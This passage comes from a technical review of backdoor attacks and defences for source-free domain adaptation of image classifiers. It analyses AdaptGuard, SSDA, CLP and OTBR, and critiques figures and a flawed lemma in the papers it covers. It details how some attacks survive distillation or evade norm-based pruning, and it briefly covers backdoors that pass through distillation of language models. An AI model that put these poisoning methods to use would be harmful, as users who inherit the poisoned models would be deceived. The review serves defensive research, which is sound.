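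CLIP's predictions give the user a second check on the pseudo-labels, which SHOT and NRC lack. If the source model mislabels ordinary target images, CLIP may correct the labels. It is unlikely to correct a backdoor, because it too is applied only to clean images.

The user also has to trust whoever trained CLIP. If a tampered copy mislabelled one class, those errors would go directly into the pseudo-labels. A hidden trigger in CLIP is harder to pass on to the final model, because the target model learns from CLIP's predictions and does not copy its weights. The distillation results of Lee and colleagues suggest that an ordinary trigger should not survive this step, but one built on patterns common in the target images might. Jin and colleagues managed to plant their backdoor in CLIP encoders, although these were harder to compromise than a ResNet-50, so the threat is realistic enough to test.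 The evaluation Tang and colleagues describe measures accuracy, including in cases where the two domains do not share all their classes, and nobody seems to have tried a backdoored CLIP in this role.

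## Distilling the source model before adapting it

SHOT and NRC pass on a backdoor because they start from the provider's weights. AdaptGuard, the defence that Sheng and colleagues published with their attack tests at ICCV 2023, discards those weights. The user first trains a new network (the student) to reproduce the predictions of the source model (the teacher) on the target images, a technique called knowledge distillation. The user then adapts the student with SHOT or NRC as usual. The target images normally contain no trigger, so the student should learn the classes without the backdoor.

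### How AdaptGuard works

The user needs the source model, the unlabelled target images and a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs.

1. Load the ImageNet weights into the student and give it a new final layer with random weights.
2. Run the source model on every target image $x$ and store its class probabilities $q(x)$ as the teaching signal.
3. Train the student for 50 passes through the target images to match $q(x)$, both on the original image and on a perturbed copy.
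4. Every few iterations, mix the student's own predictions into $q(x)$.
5. Set the source model aside and adapt the student with SHOT or NRC, neither of which needs any change.

With $p(x)$ for the student's class probabilities and $x^{adv}$ for the perturbed copy, the loss, up to the weighting of its two terms, is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{KL}\big(q(x)\,\big\|\,p(x)\big)+D_{KL}\big(q(x)\,\big\|\,p(x^{adv})\big)\Big], \qquad D_{KL}(q\|p)=\sum_{k}q_k\log\frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

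The divergence $D_{KL}$ is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more. The term for the original image transfers the source model's knowledge of the target classes to the student. The term for the perturbed copy trains the student to give the same answer after an attacker has changed the pixels slightly, which pushes the boundaries between classes away from the images.

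The source model is a poor teacher at the start. On Office-Home it gets about four in ten target images wrong, and a student that copied it exactly would copy those errors. Step 4 is there to dampen them:

$$q(x)\leftarrow 0.6\,q(x)+0.4\,p(x)$$

After five such updates, the source model's original prediction has a weight of $0.6^5$, or about 8%, and after ten it has less than 1%. The rest comes from the student, which has been trained on all the target images and can smooth out some of the teacher's isolated mistakes. The source model still has an indirect influence, because the student learned its first predictions from it.

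Sheng and colleagues make the perturbed copies with seven steps of PGD, using pseudo-labels that they update as the student learns. They increase the permitted change to each colour value linearly from 0 to 4/255 during training, because a student with a random final layer cannot yet classify the target images and strong perturbations at that stage would interfere with learning the classes.

This takes much more computation than adaptation alone. Each image needs seven gradient passes to build its perturbed copy and two more for the loss. Over 50 epochs, this comes to about 450 passes per image, about 30 times SHOT's 15. The job is still small with a few thousand target images, but a user would notice the extra computation with VisDA-C's 55,000.

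### Defended results on Office and Office-Home

Sheng and colleagues compared AdaptGuard with three existing defences. Two are forms of adversarial training, in which a model learns from perturbed images. One is the standard PGD version, and the other, TRADES, penalises disagreement between the predictions for an image and its perturbed copy. The third, ANP, prunes neurons that are unusually sensitive to small changes in their weights, on the theory that those neurons carry the backdoor. Because ANP needs clean labelled data, Sheng and colleagues gave it half of the clean source data, which no user of model adaptation would have. ANP's results are therefore better than a real user could expect.

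The table gives average accuracy on Office-Home. The clean column uses honestly trained source models.

| Accuracy (%) | Clean | UAP | GAP | Blended | SIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHOT, no defence | 71.9 | 44.9 | 40.5 | 30.6 | 32.3 |
| SHOT with ANP | 70.3 | 48.0 | 44.1 | 26.7 | 36.2 |
| SHOT with TRADES | 70.6 | 68.1 | 65.5 | 43.3 | 55.6 |
| SHOT with PGD | 69.3 | 68.3 | 66.9 | 49.7 | 62.1 |
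| SHOT with AdaptGuard | 68.6 | 67.8 | 65.6 | 51.7 | 62.4 |
| NRC, no defence | 71.8 | 38.8 | 37.6 | 25.0 | 24.2 |
| NRC with ANP | 70.7 | 42.9 | 41.1 | 23.1 | 26.9 |
| NRC with TRADES | 63.9 | 56.7 | 52.6 | 28.7 | 31.3 |
| NRC with PGD | 65.4 | 62.5 | 59.8 | 40.5 | 49.2 |
| NRC with AdaptGuard | 68.6 | 67.3 | 65.5 | 50.3 | 60.6 |

AdaptGuard removes nearly all the effect of the universal perturbations. With SHOT, UAP lowers the defended model's accuracy by 0.8 points and GAP lowers it by 3.0. The defense also reduces clean accuracy by 3.3 points, about a quarter of what adaptation had gained over the unadapted source model.

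For SHOT users concerned only with universal perturbations, though, PGD training is slightly better on every measure, including clean accuracy. The case for AdaptGuard is stronger with NRC. With that method, PGD training lowers clean accuracy by 6.4 points, twice as much as AdaptGuard does, and AdaptGuard's lead under attack ranges from 4.8 points for UAP to 11.4 for SIG.

AdaptGuard is also stronger than PGD training against backdoors on the smaller Office benchmark, where undefended backdoors do the most damage. Under the Blended attack on Office, SHOT reaches 61.5% with AdaptGuard and 37.1% with PGD training, while NRC reaches 59.8% and 42.1%. SHOT's clean accuracy falls from 88.8% to 85.8% with AdaptGuard and to 88.2% with PGD training.

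ANP did badly even with its extra data. Pruning backdoored source models trained on Office-Home's real-world photographs left clean accuracy at about 2% after SHOT. Those tasks lower ANP's averages, but on the other nine it still raised accuracy under the Blended attack only from 32.2% to 35.3%, while AdaptGuard reached 51.7%.

### Is the remaining damage a backdoor?

Under the Blended attack, AdaptGuard still leaves a large gap between the SHOT-adapted student's accuracy on untouched Office-Home images (68.1%) and on triggered ones (51.7%). Part of the backdoor may have survived distillation, or the backdoor may be gone and the trigger may just make the images harder to recognise. Blending a cartoon into a photograph at a mixing ratio of 0.1 can shift a colour value by up to 25 levels out of 255, more than six times the change the student was trained to withstand.

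The distillation experiments of Lee and colleagues favour the second reading, since the Blended backdoor almost disappeared in their fresh student. But they used ImageNet with plenty of clean data, and their students learned partly from true labels, whereas AdaptGuard's student has only the source model's labels. Attacked accuracy alone can't show which reading is correct. We would also need the defended model's ASR and the accuracy, on the same triggered images, of an AdaptGuard student distilled from a clean source model.

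### Which component does the work

In an ablation of AdaptGuard, Sheng and colleagues found that distillation alone does little against universal adversarial perturbations (UAPs). The perturbed copies provide most of the protection. This fits the main results, where PGD training alone does as well as AdaptGuard against UAPs under SHOT.

It also makes sense because universal perturbations can transfer between separately trained networks, so replacing the weights does not stop them. The two models here are probably similar, because the student starts from ImageNet weights and source models on these benchmarks usually do too.

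Training on the perturbed copies works even though AdaptGuard limits their changes to 4/255 and the universal patterns it is tested against reach 10/255. Perturbations computed for each image did more damage to the undefended models than the larger universal patterns did, so training against them also protects against much of the damage the universal patterns can do.

Sheng and colleagues also tested AdaptGuard against image-specific perturbations, and they present the result as evidence that the framework can handle attacks other than the universal ones it was built for. These perturbations were again generated from the source model. After AdaptGuard, the source model resembles the adapted model less closely than before, so the attack should lose some strength for that reason alone. The test doesn't cover the stronger attacker who can compute gradients on the adapted model.

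### Some figures need checking

On Office, AdaptGuard reports the same accuracy under UAP for SHOT and NRC, at 86.4%, 83.7% and 85.1% for the three source domains. These results should differ because the two algorithms produce different models, and their clean accuracies do differ, at 88.2%, 83.7% and 85.4% for SHOT and 91.0%, 85.3% and 85.2% for NRC. Sheng and colleagues also report identical UAP rows for the two methods on DomainNet126. The most likely explanation is a copying error. On Office, the repeated numbers are closer to SHOT's clean accuracy, so the NRC row is probably the wrong one.

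The SIG results on Office look odd too. AdaptGuard reaches 81.5% with NRC but only 60.5% with SHOT, although the two methods are within two points of each other on Office-Home. SHOT's three SIG figures (59.7%, 61.4% and 60.4%) closely resemble its Blended figures (60.3%, 63.1% and 61.0%), though this may be chance. If SHOT's SIG entry is right, AdaptGuard only ties with PGD training there.

None of this affects the Office-Home table, where the UAP rows differ as they should, so that table is safer to rely on. The code is public, so anyone with the datasets could rerun the doubtful cases, but nobody appears to have done so. No independent test of AdaptGuard from 2024 to 2026 has turned up. Sheng and colleagues proposed a defence against poisoned target data in 2024 and described AdaptGuard as earlier work, but they compared their defence only with CLP and fine-pruning, which combines pruning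 with further training.

### What the student can still inherit

AdaptGuard requires the user to trust whoever supplied the ImageNet weights instead of the source provider. This is usually safer, because the user can pick a widely used copy of the weights from an established publisher, whereas the source model comes from only one provider. But the ImageNet weights could also contain a backdoor. Jin and colleagues built a dormant one that activates when a user fine-tunes a pre-trained encoder, as AdaptGuard does. Users should choose the ImageNet weights independently rather than accept a copy that the source provider recommends.

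The student also learns the teacher's mistakes. The moving average can smooth out scattered errors, but it can do little if the source model is consistently wrong about a whole group of images. A provider who wants the user's model to confuse two classes can therefore do so without a trigger, by training the source model to confuse them on ordinary images. The student will then learn the same mistake. Training on the perturbed copies may even reinforce it, since this teaches the student to keep its label when the pixels change, even if the label is wrong.

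### Backdoors built to survive distillation

Distillation removed all four ordinary backdoors that Lee and colleagues tested on ImageNet. Even for Refool, which disguises its trigger as a reflection, the ASR dropped from 97.7% in the teacher to 0.8% in the student. However, an attacker who expects the user to distil can design a backdoor that survives, as image researchers had shown by the time AdaptGuard appeared. The backdoor in *INK* (2023) makes the teacher give the attacker's label to some of the student's own training images. The student's ASR was about equal to the teacher's or higher.

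The backdoor that Lee and colleagues built from patterns already present in clean images works in the same way. Their method, Discover-and-Relabel, finds the pattern by automatic search. Let $\phi(x)$ be the part of an image that will hold the trigger, such as a square of 4 by 4 pixels in the bottom right corner. The attacker looks for the version of that square, $p^*$, around which the largest number of real images cluster tightly:

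$$p^*=\arg\min_{p}\ \mathrm{quantile}_{\rho}\big\{d(\phi(x),p)\big\}, \qquad R(x)=1\ \text{ if }\ d(\phi(x),p^*)<t_\rho$$

For each candidate $p$, the attacker measures its distance $d$ to the same square in 10,000 training images and finds the smallest distance that covers a share $\rho$ of them. The attacker picks the candidate for which this distance is shortest and uses that distance as the threshold $t_\rho$. The attacker then relabels the images with $R(x)=1$, setting $\rho$ to 5% for the corner square and 3% for the low-frequency version.

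The pattern also has to occur in the student's training images, but two further tests by Lee and colleagues suggest that a user cannot rely on the domain gap to keep it out. When the student trained on COCO, a different collection of everyday photographs, the ASR was 100% for both versions of the attack. When it trained on synthetic images rendered with OpenGL, the ASR was 94.8% for the corner square and 100% for the low-frequency pattern. The OpenGL result is less worrying because those students classified only about 15% of clean images correctly and nobody would deploy them, but the backdoor still transferred when most of the useful knowledge did not.

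A user might be able to detect the attack from the teacher's errors on clean images. Relabelling real images makes the teacher misclassify them, and the clean accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.7% to 73.1% with the corner square and to 74.6% with the low-frequency pattern. The user has no unpoisoned model for comparison, but can count the predictions for each class. In a 65-class task with even classes, each should receive about 1.5% of the images, so an extra 3% would make the attacker's class three times too large. An uneven class mix would produce the same sign, so the user would have to look at the images in the enlarged class to tell the difference. An attacker can also make detection harder by poisoning fewer images. With a ResNet-18 teacher, relabelling 1% of the images for the low-frequency pattern left clean accuracy unchanged and still gave an ASR of 99.7% in the teacher.

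Research on language models suggests the same mechanism. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) found that earlier backdoors in large language models mostly failed to transfer to the student, and attributed this to triggers that rarely occur in the distillation data. Backdoors designed with that data in mind did transfer, and the attacker needed only a dataset from an overlapping domain to design them. In model adaptation, the source provider knows at least the classes of the target images, and often the kind of image.

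Wang and Zhao (2025), in *BackWeak*, describe another route, which doesn't need the pattern to occur in the student's data. The attacker trains an honest teacher and then computes a trigger so faint that an honest model hardly reacts to it. If $G(x)$ is the image with the trigger, $f$ an honest model and $p_0$ the share of clean images that $f$ assigns to the attacker's class $y_t$, the trigger counts as weak when

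$$\Pr_{x}\big[f(G(x))=y_t\big]\le p_0+\epsilon_t$$

for a small $\epsilon_t$, at most about 0.1. The attacker then fine-tunes the teacher on triggered images with a very low learning rate. Wang and Zhao suppose that ordinary backdoor training, with its larger steps, stores the backdoor separately from the normal task and leaves no trace of it in the outputs on clean images. Small steps entangle the two, so that the clean outputs shift slightly and the student picks up the bias. They report high attack success across several datasets, student architectures and distillation methods, with an attacker who knows neither the student's design nor its training images.

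In this attack's main setting, the attacker and victim draw images from similar distributions, whereas in model adaptation the distributions differ by definition. AdaptGuard's perturbed copies might also weaken such a faint trigger. On the other hand, AdaptGuard's student has no true labels to counteract the teacher's bias. Neither this attack nor Discover-and-Relabel seems to have been tried against AdaptGuard. Both are better tests of it than the 2023 backdoors, which were not designed to survive distillation.

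Wang and Zhao also question earlier attacks on distillation, such as ADBA and SCAR, which simulate the victim's training with a stand-in student and optimise the trigger against it. They argue that many of the resulting triggers are adversarial perturbations strong enough to cause errors in a model with no backdoor. If so, distillation can't stop them, because they don't depend on a backdoor passing from teacher to student. In AdaptGuard, only the training on perturbed copies could help. Tests of a distillation defence should therefore also run the trigger on a clean student. Otherwise, a lack of robustness will look like a backdoor that survived distillation.

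Finally, the supplier of the target images can attack the model through distillation. *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (2025) plants a backdoor in a student whose teacher is clean. The attacker alters images until the clean teacher assigns them to the target class, adds the trigger and puts them in the distillation data. The student then associates the trigger with that class, and the attack works with 10% of the data poisoned. AdaptGuard distils on the target images and then adapts on them again, so a poisoned image could do harm in both steps.

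## Suppressing suspect channels during adaptation

Unlike AdaptGuard, which discards every weight the provider supplied, SSDA (Secure Source-Free Domain Adaptation) keeps most of them. Ahmed and colleagues published this defence with their attack tests at ICCV 2023. The user switches off the parts of the network that seem most likely to respond to a trigger, then retrains the rest to weaken any remaining backdoor.

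Ahmed and colleagues rule out several older defences for lack of data, including SPECTRE, Neural Cleanse and NAD. SPECTRE looks for poisoned samples in the training set, which only the provider has. Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pattern that moves any image into a given class, then trains the model to ignore it. NAD fine-tunes a copy of the model on clean labelled images and uses the copy to guide the repair of the original. Ruling out Neural Cleanse for lack of target labels may be too strict, since its search needs only clean images and a user could try pseudo-labels for the repair, but Ahmed and colleagues did not test that. The only defence they could run was CLP, whose central idea SSDA borrows.

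### Why a large norm is suspicious

A convolutional layer consists of many channels. Each channel has its own filter, a small block of weights that slides over the layer's input and produces one map of responses. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, proposed to find the backdoor channels from these weights alone. A trigger changes an image only slightly but flips the model's answer, so some channels must react to it very strongly. The spectral norm measures how strongly a linear map $A$ can react:

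$$\sigma(A)=\max_{x\neq 0}\frac{\|Ax\|_2}{\|x\|_2}$$

This is the largest factor by which $A$ can stretch any input. Multiplying such factors layer by layer gives an upper bound on how much channel $k$ of layer $l$ can change when the image changes:

$$\|F_k^{(l)}\|_{Lip}\ \le\ \|w_k^{(l)}\|_{Lip}\,\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}\sigma\big(W^{(i)}\big)$$

Here $F_k^{(l)}$ is the function from the image to that channel's output, and its Lipschitz constant is the largest possible ratio of output change to input change. All channels in a layer share the same product, so the user can compare them using only the norm of each channel's own filter. CLP (Channel Lipschitzness-based Pruning) removes the channels whose norm is unusually high for their layer. It takes about three seconds on an ordinary processor and uses no images.

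Zheng and colleagues tested the idea on a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor. They measured how much each channel's output changed when they added the trigger, and this change correlated strongly with the norm. Xu and Koffas report in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) that FT-SAM, a fine-tuning defence, relies on a similar correlation between backdoor behaviour and the size of a neuron's weights.

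A high norm suggests that a filter serves a backdoor but doesn't prove it. The norm describes the worst case over all inputs, so a filter that responds strongly to ordinary features such as wheels or fur can have a high norm too. Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, found that some filters in backdoored networks serve the ordinary task as well as the backdoor, so removing them weakens both.

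### How SSDA works

1. In every convolutional layer of the source encoder, compute the spectral norm of each channel, along with the layer's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. Set a channel's weights to zero if its norm exceeds $\mu+\gamma s$, with $\gamma=1$. Leave the classifier alone.
2. Adapt the original, uncompressed source model to the target images with SHOT. Save the pseudo-labels from this auxiliary model after each pass through the data.
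3. Train the compressed model on the saved pseudo-labels, adding a penalty on the channel norms of its encoder.
4. Deploy the compressed model and discard the auxiliary one.

The auxiliary model still contains the backdoor, but as in distillation, its labels for clean images should not pass on an ordinary backdoor. Training two models in sequence takes up to twice as long as SHOT, and storing the labels increases memory use by at most about 1%.

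The threshold in step 1, one standard deviation above the mean, would remove about 16% of a layer's channels if their norms followed a normal distribution. Zheng and colleagues set the CLP threshold at three standard deviations for CIFAR-10 and five for Tiny ImageNet. Under the same assumption, a threshold of three would remove only about 0.1% of channels. SSDA can remove far more because the user retrains the model afterwards.

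SSDA also differs in computing the norm from the convolution weights alone. In most image classifiers, a batch normalisation step follows each convolution and rescales every channel. Zheng and colleagues fold this scaling into the weights before they compute the norm. Because SSDA leaves it out, a filter with small weights and a large scaling factor can look harmless even if it reacts strongly.

### The norm penalty is weight decay

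The penalty that Ahmed and colleagues wanted to use in step 3 is the sum of the channel norms, averaged over the $L$ layers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{snorm}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{k=1}^{K_l}\sigma\big(W_k^{l}\big)$$

Here $K_l$ is the number of channels in layer $l$, and $W_k^l$ is the filter of one channel rearranged into a matrix, with a row for each input channel and a column for each position in the filter. Computing an exact norm for every channel at every training step would be slow, so they replace it with a quantity that they present as an upper bound. Their lemma states that

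$$\sigma(A)\le \mathrm{trace}(A^{\top}A)$$

This is not true in general. Take the one-by-one matrix $A=0.5$. Its spectral norm is 0.5, but the trace is 0.25. The trace is the sum of the squared singular values, and squaring a number below one makes it smaller, so the lemma can fail whenever the norm is below one. The correct inequality has a square on the left as well:

$$\sigma(A)^2\ \le\ \mathrm{trace}(A^{\top}A)=\sum_{i,j}a_{ij}^2=\|A\|_F^2$$

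The last expression is the squared Frobenius norm, which is simply the sum of all squared entries. Adding it up over every channel and layer gives

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}_{snorm}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{k=1}^{K_l}\big\|W_k^l\big\|_F^2=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{w}w^2$$

where $w$ runs over all the convolution weights in the encoder. This is ordinary weight decay, one of the oldest techniques for regularising neural networks. With learning rate $\eta$, penalty weight $\lambda$ and $\mathcal{L}_{KT}$ for the loss on the pseudo-labels, a plain gradient step becomes

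$$w\ \leftarrow\ \Big(1-\frac{2\eta\lambda}{L}\Big)\,w-\eta\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{KT}}{\partial w}$$

The penalty therefore shrinks every weight by the same fraction, regardless of the channel's norm, so it does not single out suspect channels. A penalty on the true spectral norm would shrink a channel's norm with the same force however small it had become, and could reduce it to zero.

The penalty is unusual only in its strength. Ahmed and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 100. Since a ResNet-50 has 53 convolutional layers, the formula taken literally gives a decay coefficient of about 3.8, while typical values for image classifiers are between 0.0001 and 0.001.

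Step 1 is simple for about two-thirds of the convolutions in a ResNet-50, which use 1-by-1 filters. The matrix for such a filter has a single column, so its spectral norm is the length of the weight vector. In those layers, the user in effect removes the channels with the largest weights.

### Why weight decay could still remove a backdoor

The published results show large drops in ASR even though the lemma is wrong, possibly because training on clean target images keeps restoring the weights those images use. A weight that only the trigger uses has zero gradient on the pseudo-label loss, so it shrinks by the same fraction at every step towards zero. This fits the finding by Lee and colleagues that clean images hardly use the channels that carry an ordinary backdoor.

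Batch normalisation can undo this fading. *Four Things Everyone Should Know to Improve Batch Normalization* (2019) points out that multiplying the weights just before a normalisation layer by a constant leaves the layer's output almost unchanged. If all the weights of a trigger-detecting filter shrink together, normalisation scales the response back up and the backdoor survives. Fading can work properly only in a filter that mixes trigger weights with useful ones, because there the trigger's share of the filter falls.

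The decay may also help by speeding up learning. van Laarhoven (2017) showed in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* that weight decay has no regularising effect of its own in normalised networks. It raises the effective learning rate by keeping the weights small, since a training step of a given size changes a small weight vector proportionally more than a large one. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) likewise attributes nearly all the benefit of weight decay in such networks to the effective learning rate. SSDA may therefore work mainly because the compressed model overwrites the provider's weights faster than SHOT does.

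Running SSDA without the penalty and with a higher learning rate would test this, but nobody seems to have tried it. If the ASR fell just as far, the channel norms would contribute little to the second half of the defence.

### Results, including the weak ones

The averages in this table come from the individual task results that Ahmed and colleagues report.

| ASR with SSDA (%) | BadNets | Blended | WaNet |
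|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home, average of 12 tasks | 2.0 | 2.5 | 7.7 |
| Office-Home, worst task | 3.1 | 4.8 | 39.8 |
| Office, average of 6 tasks | 3.2 | 9.6 | 29.0 |
| Office, worst task | 3.7 | 31.7 | 56.0 |
| VisDA-C | 6.0 | not reported | 4.3 |

SSDA appears to remove BadNets completely on Office. The ASR is 2.61% on both tasks that adapt to DSLR and 3.65% on both that adapt to Webcam, which correspond to 13 of 498 images and 29 of 795. A leftover backdoor would be unlikely to produce the same ASR in models from different providers. The counted images are more likely the target class's own, which the usual ASR includes.

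WaNet is much harder to remove. It keeps an ASR of 56.02% on Amazon→DSLR, 55.42% on Webcam→DSLR and 36.98% on Amazon→Webcam. On Office-Home, it keeps 39.76% on Product→Art and 14.34% on Clipart→Art. The paper's text says that SSDA holds WaNet below 5% on every task in its main Office-Home table, but that table includes the 14.34% on Clipart→Art. Some other backdoors also partly survive. On Art→Clipart and Clipart→Art, Ahmed and colleagues report ASRs of 10.42% and 10.88% for ISSBA, and 10.52% and 19.28% for BppAttack.

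The failures tend to occur on small target sets. DSLR and Webcam are the smallest target sets in Office, and the three highest WaNet rates on Office-Home all occur when the target is Art, its smallest domain. Small target sets allow fewer training steps, which may help backdoors survive in undefended models and would also give SSDA's decay and retraining less time to work. Longer training on these sets might help, though Ahmed and colleagues do not report trying it.

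Clean accuracy stays within half a point of SHOT's on all three benchmarks. When the source model is benign, the difference is at most 0.1 points on the two tasks tested, so a user with a trustworthy provider loses little accuracy but needs more computing time.

These accuracy figures are less reassuring than they look, because Ahmed and colleagues follow SHOT's usual set-up and score the model on the same images it adapts to. The compressed model has already trained on the auxiliary model's labels for these images, so if it had only memorised them, it would match the auxiliary model's accuracy exactly. SSDA and SHOT have the same accuracy to two decimal places in 13 of the 18 Office tests. A fairer test would use new target images.

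The study also reports ASR without attacked accuracy, the measure used for AdaptGuard, so the two defences' results are not comparable.

### Which part does the work

Ahmed and colleagues also tested SSDA with parts removed, but their ablation table seems to combine two attacks. Its baseline row, with an ASR of 74.23% and 96.33%, is identical to the BadNets row in the main results, while its full-defence row is identical to the WaNet row. The first row below uses the WaNet baseline instead. This substitution makes SSDA look better, since WaNet starts from a higher ASR. Ahmed and colleagues do not say which attack the compression-only row refers to.

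| | Art→Clipart accuracy (%) | ASR (%) | Clipart→Art accuracy (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHOT, no defence | 56.70 | 93.10 | 67.94 | 98.93 |
| Compression, then SHOT | 10.84 | 42.08 | 16.73 | 66.09 |
| Compression and auxiliary labels | 56.54 | 34.78 | 67.66 | 47.55 |
| The same with $\lambda=50$ | 56.70 | 26.25 | 68.03 | 39.93 |
| The same with $\lambda=100$ (SSDA) | 56.75 | 4.31 | 68.03 | 14.34 |
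| The same with $\lambda=200$ | 20.57 | 4.79 | 8.45 | 4.82 |

Compression alone damages the model so badly that SHOT cannot repair it, because SHOT derives its pseudo-labels from the model's own features and so trains it on bad labels. With labels from the auxiliary model instead, accuracy returns almost to its original level, but the backdoor still works on a third to a half of triggered images. Adding the penalty removes this remaining backdoor effect.

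This table lacks a run with the auxiliary labels and the penalty but no compression. If that run did as well as the full defence, the user could skip step 1, and SSDA would no longer use the spectral norm.

The penalty is also hard to set. At 50 it does little, at 100 it works, and at 200 accuracy collapses. The collapse fits the learning-rate explanation. According to *Understanding the Disharmony between Weight Normalization Family and Weight Decay* (2019), excessive decay makes the effective learning rate grow without limit until training fails.

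A user without the trigger cannot measure the ASR, and so cannot use it to tune $\lambda$. But the user could compare the compressed model's predictions with the auxiliary model's labels, raise $\lambda$ until agreement starts to fall, and then lower it slightly. This would guard against collapse, since a model with 8% accuracy would disagree with most of the labels, but it would not show whether the backdoor was gone.

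### How good is CLP?

In the Office-Home Real-world→Art test with BadNets, CLP cut accuracy to 56.53% and left an ASR of 15.00%. SSDA reduced the ASR to 3.05% and kept accuracy at 74.17%. Ahmed and colleagues applied CLP once, after adaptation, with no retraining to recover the lost accuracy. They do not give the threshold, which strongly affects CLP's results. Zheng and colleagues recommend three to four standard deviations for most networks but found that about nine worked best for a VGG-16.

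Results from other studies vary even more. All three columns below show the ASR after CLP on CIFAR-10. The middle column comes from *Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024).

| ASR after CLP (%) | Zheng and colleagues | Lin and colleagues | Xu and Koffas |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.38 | 77.50 | 49.02 |
| Blended | 1.90 | 99.74 | 0.54 |
| WaNet | 0.56 | 78.42 | 2.12 |

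Lin and colleagues used a ResNet-18 variant that normalises before each convolution instead of after it. CLP combines the two steps in a way that suits this order less well. This might explain some of the gap, but a user can't know in advance which column applies, so CLP by itself is too unreliable to clean an inherited model.

### Later defences that need no labels

Some alternatives to SSDA ask no more of the user. The most similar is an earlier method from *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (Pang, Sun and colleagues, 2022). It replaces some of the suspect model's weights with random ones, more in the deep layers than in the shallow ones, then trains the result to match the original model's outputs on clean unlabelled images. On CIFAR-10, this cut the ASR of BadNets from 99.93% to 3.00% and lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. Both methods damage a copy of the model and then repair it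 with labels from the undamaged original, but Pang and colleagues choose the weights to replace at random, without using norms. They also report that cleansing with images from outside the original classes works well against most attacks, which is encouraging for model adaptation, where the images come from a new domain. Ahmed and colleagues did not include this method in their comparison.

Lin and colleagues went further and removed the need for images. Their method, OTBR, has two stages:

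- The user trains a copy of the model to do as badly as possible on random noise with random labels. The neurons whose weights change most in the process tend to be the ones that carry the backdoor, so the user prunes them from the original model.
- The user aligns the pruned model's neurons with those of the original model, using a technique called optimal transport, and averages the two sets of weights. This dilutes the backdoor and restores most of the lost accuracy.

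Lin and colleagues count a defence as successful if the ASR falls below 20% and accuracy drops by less than 10 points. OTBR succeeded in all 16 combinations of attack and dataset and lowered accuracy by an average of 3.0 points, while CLP succeeded in 2. OTBR's averaging step is essential, since a model with the SSBA backdoor had 40.6% accuracy after pruning alone and 85.3% after averaging.

Because OTBR needs only the weights, a user could clean the source model with OTBR and then run SHOT or NRC as usual. There appears to be no test of this combination, and OTBR's experiments measure accuracy on the original domain, where the model performs much better than on a new one.

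### Backdoors with unremarkable norms

Searching for channels with high norms works only if the attacker does not try to avoid them. In their study of filter size, Li and colleagues found that two existing attacks, DFST and LIRA, can produce backdoor filters with small weights, and that penalizing large weights did not fully remove these filters.

Xu and Koffas built an attack, Grond, to defeat this kind of defence. The attacker computes a faint universal perturbation that pushes images towards the target class and adds it to training images from that class, so all labels stay correct. After every pass through the data, the attacker calculates the same channel norms as CLP and replaces the weights of any outlier channel with the layer's average. This forces the backdoor to spread across many channels, so that none stands out.

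After channel Lipschitzness-based pruning (CLP), the Grond backdoor attack still had a success rate of 87.89% on CIFAR-10 and 93.83% on a 200-class subset of ImageNet. Xu and Koffas also pruned the channels that reacted most to the trigger, which a real defender could not do without knowing the trigger. Clean accuracy fell as well, so even a defender who knew the trigger could not separate the backdoor from the ordinary task.

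Against Grond, the first step of SSDA would still zero about a sixth of the channels, because its threshold is relative to each layer, but these would no longer be the channels responsible for the backdoor. The retraining would then have to remove it. That seems unlikely to work, since FT-SAM, which fine-tunes on clean labelled images and corrects unusually large weights, left Grond with an ASR of 80.07% on CIFAR-10.

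Like the triggers that Wang and Zhao criticise, Grond's trigger is an adversarial perturbation (in this case of up to 8/255) and might fool an honest model too. In one of their tests, Xu and Koffas report an honest model's clean accuracy but not its attack success rate (ASR).

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer attack that changes only the classifier's output layer and leaves the encoder's weights untouched. It exploits directions in feature space that separate one class from another, which any trained classifier already contains. The attacker picks the direction from a source class to the target class, amplifies it in an extra linear layer just before the output, and merges that layer into the output layer, so the finished network has the normal architecture. The attacker then computes a trigger that moves images along the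 chosen direction. Eggen and colleagues conjecture that no practical test can tell such a model from a clean one. In their experiments, pruning with fine-tuning, clipping the weights and adding noise to them all failed to remove the backdoor unless they also made the model unusable.

SSDA compresses and penalises only the encoder, and SHOT freezes the classifier, so the altered classifier weights would reach the user's final model unchanged. But the trigger has to pass through the encoder to work, and retraining the encoder might prevent that. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, urge researchers to test defences against attackers who know about them. SSDA does not appear to have been tested this way with either Grond or the attack by Eggen and colleagues.

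## Adapting when the target classes are unevenly represented

AdaptGuard and SSDA leave the adaptation itself to SHOT or NRC, which assume that all classes are about equally common in the target data. A user who has cleaned an inherited model still depends on this assumption, which real data often violate. *Class-imbalanced Domain Adaptation* (Tan, Peng and Saenko, 2019) gives the example of a driving system that moves from the countryside to a city centre, where the proportions of pedestrians and cars are different.

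### Imbalance and label shift

Write $p_k$ for the share of class $k$ in the source data and $q_k$ for its share in the target data. Two ratios describe how uneven the classes are:

$$\mu=\frac{\max_k q_k}{\min_k q_k}, \qquad M_k=\frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

The imbalance factor $\mu$ compares the largest and smallest classes within one domain and equals 1 when all classes are equally common. $M_k$ compares the two domains and equals 1 when class $k$ has the same share in both. If source and target both contain 100 cars for every bicycle, the imbalance is severe but there is no label shift. If the source has that mix but the target is balanced, there is label shift.

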